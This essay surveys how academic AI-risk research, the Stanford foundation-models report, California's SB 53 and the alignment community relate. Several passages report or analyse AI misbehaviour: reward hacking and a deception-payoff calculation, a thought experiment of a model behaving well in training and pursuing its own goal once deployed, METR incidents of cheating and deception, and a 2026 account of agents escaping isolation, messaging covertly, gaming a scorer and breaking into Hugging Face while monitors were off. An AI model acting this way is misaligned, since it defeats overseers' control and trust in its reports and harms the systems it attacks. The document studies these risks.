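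Papers written jointly by academics and companies covered much the same subjects as papers by companies alone, such as efficiency and translation, and rarely took up the academics' concerns about bias, misinformation or how models work internally. Movva and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many joint papers come from students' internships, where the company's priorities carry more weight.

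Academic attention also shifted toward newer problems, such as attacks that get around a model's safeguards. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that the share of this research about bias and fairness has declined since mid-2023, as has the share about limitations in language and culture. The concerns that Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised in 2021 became a smaller part of the research, but researchers did not necessarily abandon them, because a smaller share of a fast-growing field can still mean more papers.

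### From Stanford to California law

This research influenced company practice most directly through California's state government. Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) published their advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* the following June.

The group included many of the people behind the work described above. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers, Liang and Daniel Ho were senior advisors, and Alexander Wan, who led the 2025 Transparency Index, helped write the report. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that independent evaluators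 and whistleblowers have legal protection, and that developers report serious incidents.

This advice probably affected the law. Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. A few weeks after the report appeared, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added requirements that large developers publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, and he cited the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September.

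SB 53 is legally binding, unlike Stanford's Transparency Index, but it requires much less disclosure. It mainly covers catastrophic risks from the largest models, and it does not make developers reveal the computation or energy used for a model. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about, and suggest governments consider further rules.

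## What did the report say about AI alignment?

Four of the Stanford report's more than 200 pages cover catastrophic risks, the main subject of SB 53. In *AI safety and alignment*, Tamkin, Keeling and colleagues write that current foundation models "may be far from posing such risks", but they think the models can do so many things that safety researchers should revisit their old questions. Tamkin had also helped summarize the 2020 meeting on GPT-3, where the examples of misalignment were much smaller problems, such as a wrong age in a sentence.

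### Problems from before GPT-3

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill people or greatly reduce their welfare across the world or over generations, as a nuclear war might. Tamkin and colleagues consider such risks from AI more speculative than misuse or security flaws, but also far greater. The control problem is how to get the benefits of an advanced AI system while keeping enough control over it to prevent catastrophe. Tamkin and colleagues add that a technical solution to this problem would not be enough, because someone must also ensure that developers use it and do not deploy unsafe systems.

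For about a decade, most research on this problem had concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The alignment community worries that this reward is only a measurable substitute for what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns the reward without doing what the designers intended. In one of the section's examples, a program for landing aircraft earned a perfect score by applying huge forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator.

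A system is corrigible if people can correct mistakes in its design while it is running. This is hard to guarantee in a system that pursues a goal. For example, a program that maximizes deliveries would make fewer if someone changed it to account for road safety, so preventing the change would serve its goal.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

The usual accounts of value alignment and corrigibility assume that designers give the system a reward to maximize, but GPT-3's developers had only trained it to predict the next word. Tamkin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must rethink what both ideas mean for foundation models, though they do not do this themselves.

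The report's main reason for concern is that a model may learn goal-directed behavior from data produced by people, without anyone training it to pursue a goal. A language model may need to learn how to construct arguments to predict the next word of a persuasive essay well, and the right prompt could bring out this ability. A robot trained to imitate people in videos might try to punch its operator if some of the videos showed boxing matches. Developers could not discover this by checking the training objective, because it would be the same if the videos showed only cooking.

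Models trained to predict can also have the older problem of reward hacking. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 system, learns to continue records of past behavior, each labeled with the reward it earned. If a user asks for a high reward, the model continues with actions that usually earn one. If the reward is badly chosen, the model can exploit it much as a reinforcement learner would.

The training objective also differs from what users want. A language model learns to continue every document in its training text, whether or not the document is true, while most users want a true or helpful answer. If the prompt reads like the start of a conspiracy website, a perfect predictor would continue the conspiracy, so making the model a better predictor does not solve this problem.

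Tamkin and colleagues suggest training agents on ordinary-language descriptions of actions, so that people could give instructions in words and read the model's own description of its task. They warn that this description might be unreliable, and that a model could learn deception from human data. They also anticipate a return to reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Training many agents together in a rich simulated world might encourage deception, persuasion and strategic planning.

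### Why a failed test proves little

In the near term, Tamkin and colleagues want researchers to describe and forecast what existing models can do. This is difficult partly because people can apply a model to countless tasks, so a list of planned uses will miss many of them. Abilities also change with scale. For example, users could control GPT-3 through prompts, but GPT-2 had shown only faint signs of this.

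A model's result on a single task depends on how the prompt is written. GPT-3 became much better at addition when people put commas in the numbers, probably because the commas split long numbers into regular pieces. Anyone who tested it only without commas would have underestimated its ability. HELM later found that the format of a prompt could have similarly large effects.

A model's failure at a task shows only that the prompts someone tried did not work. Nobody can try every prompt, so Tamkin and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say for certain that any task is beyond a model's reach. This weakens any argument that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. Careful testing can reduce the remaining doubt, but the section does not discuss how much doubt would be acceptable.

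### Two routes to catastrophe

The first route is a failure of robustness, in which a model behaves badly on data unlike its training data. Tamkin and colleagues imagine this happening in weapons systems, in energy or food production, or across a large part of the economy. They think foundation models increase the danger because organizations may adapt the same model for many critical functions, including safeguards meant to catch each other's mistakes.

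Suppose a power plant has three automatic safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the times it is needed. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if all three rely on the same model, and 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a flaw they share, they fail together about one time in 2,000, or 500 times as often. A small shared flaw can cancel most of the benefit of having several safeguards.

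Prediction systems have already failed together in a mild way without sharing a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, describes how the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted unrelated systems at the same time. People suddenly changed what they bought, which threw off online retailers' algorithms and affected systems for managing stock and detecting fraud. A shared foundation model would add another common cause of failure, inside the systems themselves. So far, the best evidence that products fail together comes from test recordings, photographs and reviews. The Stanford section does not estimate how many critical systems might come to depend on one model.

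The second route is a badly specified goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tamkin and colleagues give the current example of a recommendation system that maximizes clicks or viewing time and may promote polarization or media addiction. A foundation model could adapt to each of the many smaller problems involved in raising a company's profit or a country's GDP. An institution that used one this way might reach its target while causing environmental or geopolitical harm. This could happen without any system resisting its owners, so it is more plausible than the older stories about machines that refuse correction. It is also less specific to AI, because institutions already pursue profit and GDP at the expense of other things.

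### Steinhardt's argument

In October 2021, Steinhardt argued that the Stanford group's two themes, emergence and homogenization, led to more alarming conclusions than the group had drawn. He thought emergence, by which he meant qualitative change that comes from scale, would quickly produce new dangers, and homogenization would slow the response to them.

He estimated that a new ability takes six months to five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere. For example, in-context learning had spread widely within three years of its first hint in 2018. Institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. Governments took more than a year to develop a full policy response to the coronavirus, and were still struggling with global warming after decades.

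The estimate is based on a few abilities that people already knew had become important, so it provides little evidence about abilities that spread slowly or not at all. The pandemic and climate change are also unusually hard tests for governments. But his comparison looks reasonable for AI law so far, since California passed SB 53 almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Steinhardt's use of homogenization is more original. Developers build foundation models from enormous collections of text, images and code that are hard to replace, and he pointed out that even known stereotypes remained unfixed. Once many organizations depend on systems built on years of flawed data, nobody can simply start again. Bommasani and colleagues had instead stressed that one improvement to a shared model can help every product built on it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the flaw. A company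 can quickly add a filter to its own service, but it may not know how to remove a bias if it hasn't found the cause.

Besides the misuse of hacking skills, Steinhardt warned that autonomous weapons could upset the balance of power. He also expected models to become deceptive as they got better at planning and more aware of their surroundings. Developers were increasingly training models on people's ratings, which reward whatever looks good to the rater, and more capable models would be better at misleading raters. He wanted people to start thinking a decade ahead by forecasting progress and looking for dangerous behavior in current models.

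He also pointed to a white paper on technical work, probably *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote. It lists four problems that researchers could already work on: making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering systems toward what people want, and reducing the dangers of deployment.

### Thought experiments and measurements

Steinhardt developed his argument in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays from early 2022. In "Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different", he wrote that people who predict AI by extending current trends ignore one trend, that new kinds of behavior keep interrupting the others. He counted four interruptions, around 1995, around 2015, in 2020 and in 2021. He admitted that the list probably favored recent events, which weakens his claim that they were becoming more frequent.

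People usually predict how AI will fail by looking at existing systems or at humans. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* proposes using thought experiments as well, because the other two sources each have weaknesses. The best example is in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, which describes a model that plans far ahead and has a different goal from its trainers. If it pursues that goal during training, the trainers will change it. It therefore does better by behaving in training exactly as they want, and pursuing its own goal only after they deploy it.

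Steinhardt at first found this idea crazy, and he still doubted it would happen as described. It is unclear why training would give a model such a goal, since a model that really wanted what its trainers wanted would do just as well in training. Detailed stories about the future are also almost always wrong. But he expected something like it, with different details, and concluded that researchers should supervise both a model's answers and how it reaches them.

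The last essay is more hopeful. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network, and as far as he knew, every network since then had the same weakness, despite large changes in design. If findings hold up this well, experiments on today's models can teach people about later ones. He made an exception for a deceptive system much smarter than people, which could distort the measurements, and thought people should aim never to build one.

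In 2023, he used a simple calculation to explain why deception might appear suddenly. Suppose human raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deceptive answer 6.5 if they miss the deception, and 1 if they catch it. If the deception succeeds with probability *p*, it pays only when

6.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 6

which means that *p* must be above about 91%. A model that maximized its ratings would be honest until it had become very good at deceiving. Steinhardt acknowledged that the change would be smoother in practice, because some questions make deception easier than others.

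### Deception in tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analyzed 44 incidents of AI misbehavior. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), about 25 involved deception, and in five the deception could have fooled users even on closer review. On tasks that take eight hours or more, at least 16% of the successful runs involved cheating. The summary also mentions an agent in Anthropic's own testing that cheated on a problem and widened a confidence interval to make its answer look plausible.

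This confirms that models sometimes deceive, as Steinhardt expected. It does not show how often, because METR chose the 44 incidents for their misbehavior. The summary attributes the cheating to training that rewards results even when the model gets them dishonestly, which is broader than his concern about human raters. In most of the 25 cases, a careful user could probably have noticed the deception, so the models deceived before they were very good at it. That counts against a sharp threshold, though a model that is checked only carelessly in training could learn to deceive long before it could fool a careful person.

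None of these cases requires a hidden long-term goal like the one in Steinhardt's thought experiment. Most look like attempts to pass off a bad answer as a good one.

### July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without any person directing them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills with weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

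OpenAI lists reward hacking as a main cause. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the expected answer by cheating, but they continued because they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so continuing did not improve their scores. The agents exploited flaws in real companies' computers for much the same reason that the aircraft program in the Stanford section exploited a flaw in a simulator.

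METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, independently examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that about 700 joined the attack. Most often they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators found that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although one of the worst examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

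Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered this cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in the records OpenAI published in August, some agents called the attack unauthorized or unethical in their written reasoning. Some of these refused to take part. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a different agent posted a message telling it to go.

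The attack supports several claims in Tamkin and colleagues' section. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training that allowed agents to cooperate, which resembles the section's warning about training many agents together. But the section described a hypothetical simulation that encouraged deception, and here ordinary teamwork may have been enough to cause the behavior.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that models absorb goals from human text. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. This suggests that the cheating stems from the older problem of rewards in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to study such causes more thoroughly, including whether misbehavior appeared suddenly and which training runs produced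 it.

The attack also does not show that the models resist correction. After OpenAI rebuilt the server the agents had used to communicate, the agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. But they were trying to pass a test, and some deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. Neither OpenAI's account nor Greenblatt's describes any agent trying to keep people from changing its goals.

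Hundreds of copies of one model misbehaved at once, but this was not a correlated failure of critical systems either. The copies misbehaved partly because they influenced each other, and such influence could make copies fail together even if the original flaw affected only a few of them. Tamkin and colleagues had considered only flaws that separate systems inherit from the same model.

Nobody has reported harm on the scale of a global catastrophe. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and that its own customers' data was unaffected. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Still, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models are reaching a level that could allow real loss of control. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the view that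 such risks are far off, though they are not independent evidence. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's report, and their inquiry covered only one week.

### Slow institutions

Steinhardt correctly expected hacking, and the attack came less than five years after he wrote. But he expected people to misuse the models' hacking ability, and he listed deception separately as a danger from the models' own objectives. In the July attack, the hacking also came from the models' own objectives.

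He was also partly right about slow responses. An agent left its first message for others during training on May 12. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not realize that the agents were communicating this way or what it meant. An alert about unusual activity came on July 19, more than two months after the first message, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

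OpenAI had monitors that check models' written reasoning, much as Tamkin and colleagues had hoped people could read a model's description of its task, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The delay came from not using them and from poor communication inside the company.

Steinhardt's claim about homogenization remains untested. No outside product depended on the unreleased model, so OpenAI could isolate it and delay other training within weeks. A similar flaw would be harder to repair in a model that thousands of companies already use, especially an open one, and OpenAI expects open models to have comparable abilities soon.

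## How close were academic risk research and the alignment community?

In 2021, academic researchers and the alignment community worried about many of the same things, but academics focused on what companies chose to do and alignment researchers on what AI systems were trying to achieve. The same difference applies to a later case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get a high test score, and OpenAI was not running the monitors that would probably have caught them. An alignment researcher might start with the agents' goals, and a critic like Timnit Gebru with the company's choices. Both accounts fit the facts but lead to different remedies.

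### The two agendas

Academics also disagreed among themselves. The Stanford group's views were somewhere between those of the alignment community and those of Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who doubted that anyone should build ever larger models.

| Question | Stanford report | Bender, Gebru and colleagues | Alignment community |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might surprise people? | Abilities that nobody designed | How readily people trust fluent text | Abilities that arrive before anyone is ready, including deception |
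| What is the single point of failure? | A flawed model that many products share | A few companies and the viewpoints that dominate their data | A system with the wrong goal, running in many copies |
| What should people examine? | Each model, on many measures and likely uses | The training data, before training starts | Dangerous abilities and hidden goals |
| Who suffers? | Mostly people whom faulty or biased products treat badly | Mostly marginalized groups | Everyone, including future generations |
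| When? | Now and soon, with a few pages on later catastrophe | Now | Within years or decades |
| Whose fault is it? | A chain of organizations, from data to deployment | The companies that build and sell the models | Designers who can't specify the right goal, even if they mean well |
| What is the remedy? | Disclosure, norms and academic research | Documented data and limits on company power | Technical control, and for some people a halt to development |

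The two sides differ most on fault. If a company sells a hiring system that rejects qualified people, Bender and Gebru would hold the company responsible and not let it blame the software. Laws on liability and disclosure can deal with that kind of harm. The alignment community fears that even a careful company could lose control of a capable system, because nobody knows how to give such a system the right goal, and in that case punishing carelessness would not be enough.

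Academic risk researchers and the alignment community differ less on remedies than people often assume. In the Stanford report's section on alignment, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that a technical solution would fail if developers did not use it. By 2023, many people in the alignment community wanted to stop companies from training larger models.

### People in both fields

A few researchers worked in both fields. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. The paper turned some of the alignment community's fears into research problems. In 2021 he took part in the Stanford workshop, and he wrote that he had "quite enjoyed" the report but criticized it for not going far enough.

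Steinhardt later tried to connect the two kinds of concern for an audience at OpenAI. *Aligning Massive Models* (2023) described a traffic simulator in which one self-driving car earns a reward for raising the average speed of all the cars. A small network learned to merge smoothly onto the highway. A larger one parked on the ramp, which kept other cars off the highway and let those already there drive fast. If 20 cars travel at 60 miles an hour while one stands still, the average is about 57, higher than if all 21 travel at 50. Rewarding short commutes would have been closer to what the engineers wanted, but they had no reason to notice the difference until they used a larger network.

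Steinhardt's examples from language models included one that fairness researchers would recognize. A model gave less accurate answers to factual questions if the conversation suggested that the user had little education. Steinhardt presented this as a failure of alignment because nobody wanted the model to do it, but it is also unfair to the user.

Other people later moved between the two communities or contributed to the same work. Tamkin went to work at Anthropic. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, lists Bommasani and Liang, who led the Stanford report, as authors alongside the alignment researcher Stuart Russell. It also lists Emma Strubell, whose estimates of training emissions Bender and colleagues had cited, and Thomas Dietterich, who had called foundation models "foundations of sand". Heidy Khlaaf moved in the opposite direction, from safety engineering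 at OpenAI to the AI Now Institute. These are only a few people, and contributing to the same report doesn't mean they agree.

The 2021 report also had readers in the alignment community. Within two weeks, Rohin Shah of DeepMind featured it in an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* titled "Foundation models: a paradigm shift within AI", which also appeared on the Alignment Forum. He and Steinhardt both found its account of emergence and homogenization useful, but two opinions are too few to tell how the whole community received it.

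### What language researchers believed

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed with 32 statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. The survey's senior researcher, Samuel Bowman of New York University, listed Anthropic as a second employer when the results were published at a conference in 2023.

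Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. The published results cover only these 327, who were about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Americans were overrepresented and researchers in China, India and Japan underrepresented, probably because many respondents found the survey on Twitter.

The questions on catastrophe and artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave these results, leaving out people who took no position:

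- 58% agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field.
- 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI.
- 73% thought it plausible that automation would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

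More than a third of these researchers therefore took a central concern of the alignment community seriously, six months before ChatGPT came out. But the statement about nuclear war covers any decision by an AI system, including a mistake by a simple program that controls weapons, so respondents could agree with it without believing in systems with their own goals. Some respondents found the comparison too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to saying that AI makes decisions, because people choose the data and the uses. Bender and Gebru make the same objection.

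Women (46%) and people who considered themselves an underrepresented minority in the field (53%) were more likely to think such a catastrophe plausible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only privileged people worry about catastrophe. Michael and colleagues suggest these respondents may be more pessimistic because technology has already harmed their groups disproportionately.

Concern about future AI also went together with concern about present harm, though only weakly. Michael and colleagues found a group of opinions that tended to occur together, which combined the view that AGI is important with concern about the carbon footprint of training and the view that releasing easily misused systems is unethical. This group explained only 5.5% of the variation in answers, but the survey does not show two clearly separate camps.

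Respondents guessed fairly well how divided their colleagues were about AGI, but misjudged them badly on several other questions:

| Statement | Actual agreement | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Researchers should use more ideas from neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
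| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |

The error of 30 percentage points about scaling was the largest in the survey. Researchers who doubted that larger models were enough probably felt more isolated than they were, because they could easily have assumed that most colleagues shared the companies' enthusiasm, when fewer than one in five did.

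### Later surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It published the results of the fourth round only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading machine-learning venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less.

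The survey's respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These numbers are opinions about something that has never happened, and small changes in wording can shift them by decades. AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined estimate gave a 50% chance by 2042. For the question of when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some critics of the previous round thought that asking about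 extinction in this way encouraged people to treat it as a serious possibility.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a very different result from a different question. Only 3% of the researchers surveyed said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, which was not among the ten most common concerns. Both results can be right, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys therefore give little support to claims that researchers in general are terrified of extinction or indifferent to it.

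In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks covering both agendas over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms in the next five years to come from dangerous abilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Bender and Gebru had written about the last two, and the alignment community about the first three. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. But the definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

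### Who writes with whom

The two groups' research overlapped little, despite their shared worries. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, only 609 (9.5%) matched keywords from both lists.

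They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. The main result is that 83.1% of links joined two people on the same side. Links within safety made up 73.5% of all links involving a safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages fit together if, for every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

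(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

If researchers had each kept the same number of links but chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would have joined people on the same side. Chains of at most five co-authorship links also connected fewer safety–ethics pairs than expected by chance: 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

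Part of this separation comes from the method. Each author's label depends on the keywords in that author's papers, so writing a paper together automatically makes two people's labels more similar. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists, which suggests more overlap than the 83% figure does. The study also doesn't show whether safety and ethics researchers are any further apart than, for example, translation and speech recognition researchers are.

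Roytburg and Miller go further and claim that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people and is therefore fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when the field labels were shuffled among authors, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration doesn't depend on which authors belong to which field.

The study leaves out journals, company reports and unreviewed preprints. This matters especially for alignment, because much of the community's work appears on forums and company websites. The evidence supports the claim that safety and ethics researchers seldom wrote conference papers together, but, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, it can't show whether they read each other's work.

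### Present and future harm

The disagreement became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

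The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but Gebru and her co-authors rejected the letter in a March 31 statement published by DAIR (2023), a research institute she had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with the signatories that people need ways to tell synthetic media from real media and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions alone. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from harms already happening. They said the letter did not address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power in a few companies.

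The statement also explains how fear of future AI could help the companies. Exaggerating what a system can do makes it look more impressive and encourages people to trust its output, and describing it as an agent with its own aims draws attention away from the people who built it. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them accountable for what their products generate. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists, and workers traumatized by filtering disturbing output. They also distrusted academics who depended on technology companies for money.

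Their co-author Margaret Mitchell made the moral point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that ignoring "active harms right now" is a privilege that some people don't have. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year, which made it easier to suspect his motives. But the pause would have stopped the leading companies from training their next models, so the proposal itself is hard to see as a favor to them.

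Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, replied to this kind of criticism by saying that after extinction the other issues "cease to even matter". If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8.3 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 83 million. This is why many in the alignment community put extinction first even when they think it unlikely. But the calculation is only as reliable as the 1% estimate, and it doesn't show that anyone knows how to reduce the risk. Money might still do more good spent on a present harm that regulators know how to fix.

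In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments that partly tested the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms. People in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but little evidence about how lawmakers or foundations divide their time and money.

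Conference papers show a similar pattern. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society) used language models to classify 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers for the first time. But the ethics share stayed between 5% and 7%, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. In these aggregate figures, safety research grew without obviously replacing ethics research.

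Silva is more concerned about whose harm safety researchers study. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics abstracts do. This is partly because most work on social bias is classified as ethics by definition. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people, but this count excludes abstracts that mention nothing more specific than catastrophic risk. Including them would narrow the gap with ethics.

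Silva's figures also suggest that catastrophic risk does not dominate safety research. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, detecting deception, testing for dangerous abilities or preventing biological weapons. Most safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking their safeguards or training them to behave as intended.

### How fast would abilities grow?

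Alignment researchers, for their part, complained that academics underrated how quickly models would improve. Steinhardt had made this argument about the Stanford report in 2021, when he expected new abilities to spread faster than institutions could respond.

The surveys mostly support him. In 2022, 30% of Michael and colleagues' respondents expected funding and jobs in language processing to fall by at least half within ten years, but four years later the opposite has happened. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. In 2022, their combined estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. That date moved to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and to 2042 in 2024.

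This shows that many researchers came to think they had been too cautious, but it doesn't show that 2042 is right. It also doesn't answer Bender and Gebru's moral argument. A company can exploit workers or publish biased software however fast its models improve, and a more capable model gives it more opportunities to do so.

### Looking for common ground

According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers think safety takes money and attention from people AI already harms, while safety researchers find ethics recommendations such as "justice" too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups of people fairly. They also propose that ethics auditors use the safety field's methods for looking inside models, and that safety researchers consult the public about which values a model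 should follow, as some ethics researchers do.

A combined test would catch real problems. Some ethics papers in Silva's collection found that filters for toxic language and hate speech, and even alignment training, treated speakers of African American English worse. A safety team that measured only how much abuse its filter blocked would miss this. Conversely, in Steinhardt's example of the less educated user, studying a model's misbehavior revealed an unfair outcome.

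Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and mixed panels of reviewers, and praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for bringing both groups together. They cite broad support for the 2023 pause as a sign of agreement, but overlook that Gebru, Bender and Mitchell had publicly rejected the letter calling for it. They also say that the *International AI Safety Report* largely neglects bias and fairness. This seems unfair, since the 2025 edition has sections on bias, privacy, jobs, the environment and single points of failure.

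### Positions in late 2026

By late 2026, the alignment community's fears had become more common among researchers, and some of its members were more alarmed. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models. A pause had been divisive in 2023, but people can support one for many reasons, including the concerns about labor and company power that Gebru and Bender raised.

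The critics of extinction claims had not changed their minds. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Khlaaf said scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that AI could create a virus that kills everyone. He compared making one to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. In the same article, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project found it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into building and releasing such a virus.

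Khlaaf's standard is hard to meet for human extinction, which would leave nobody to record it, but researchers can test some of the steps toward it. They can measure whether models help people with dangerous biology, or whether models act without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Such tests would not settle how likely extinction is, but they could show which steps are becoming more plausible.

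Companies' safety policies mostly follow the alignment agenda. Silva points out that these policies usually require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control, but not when it discriminates. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and the policy of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discrimination.
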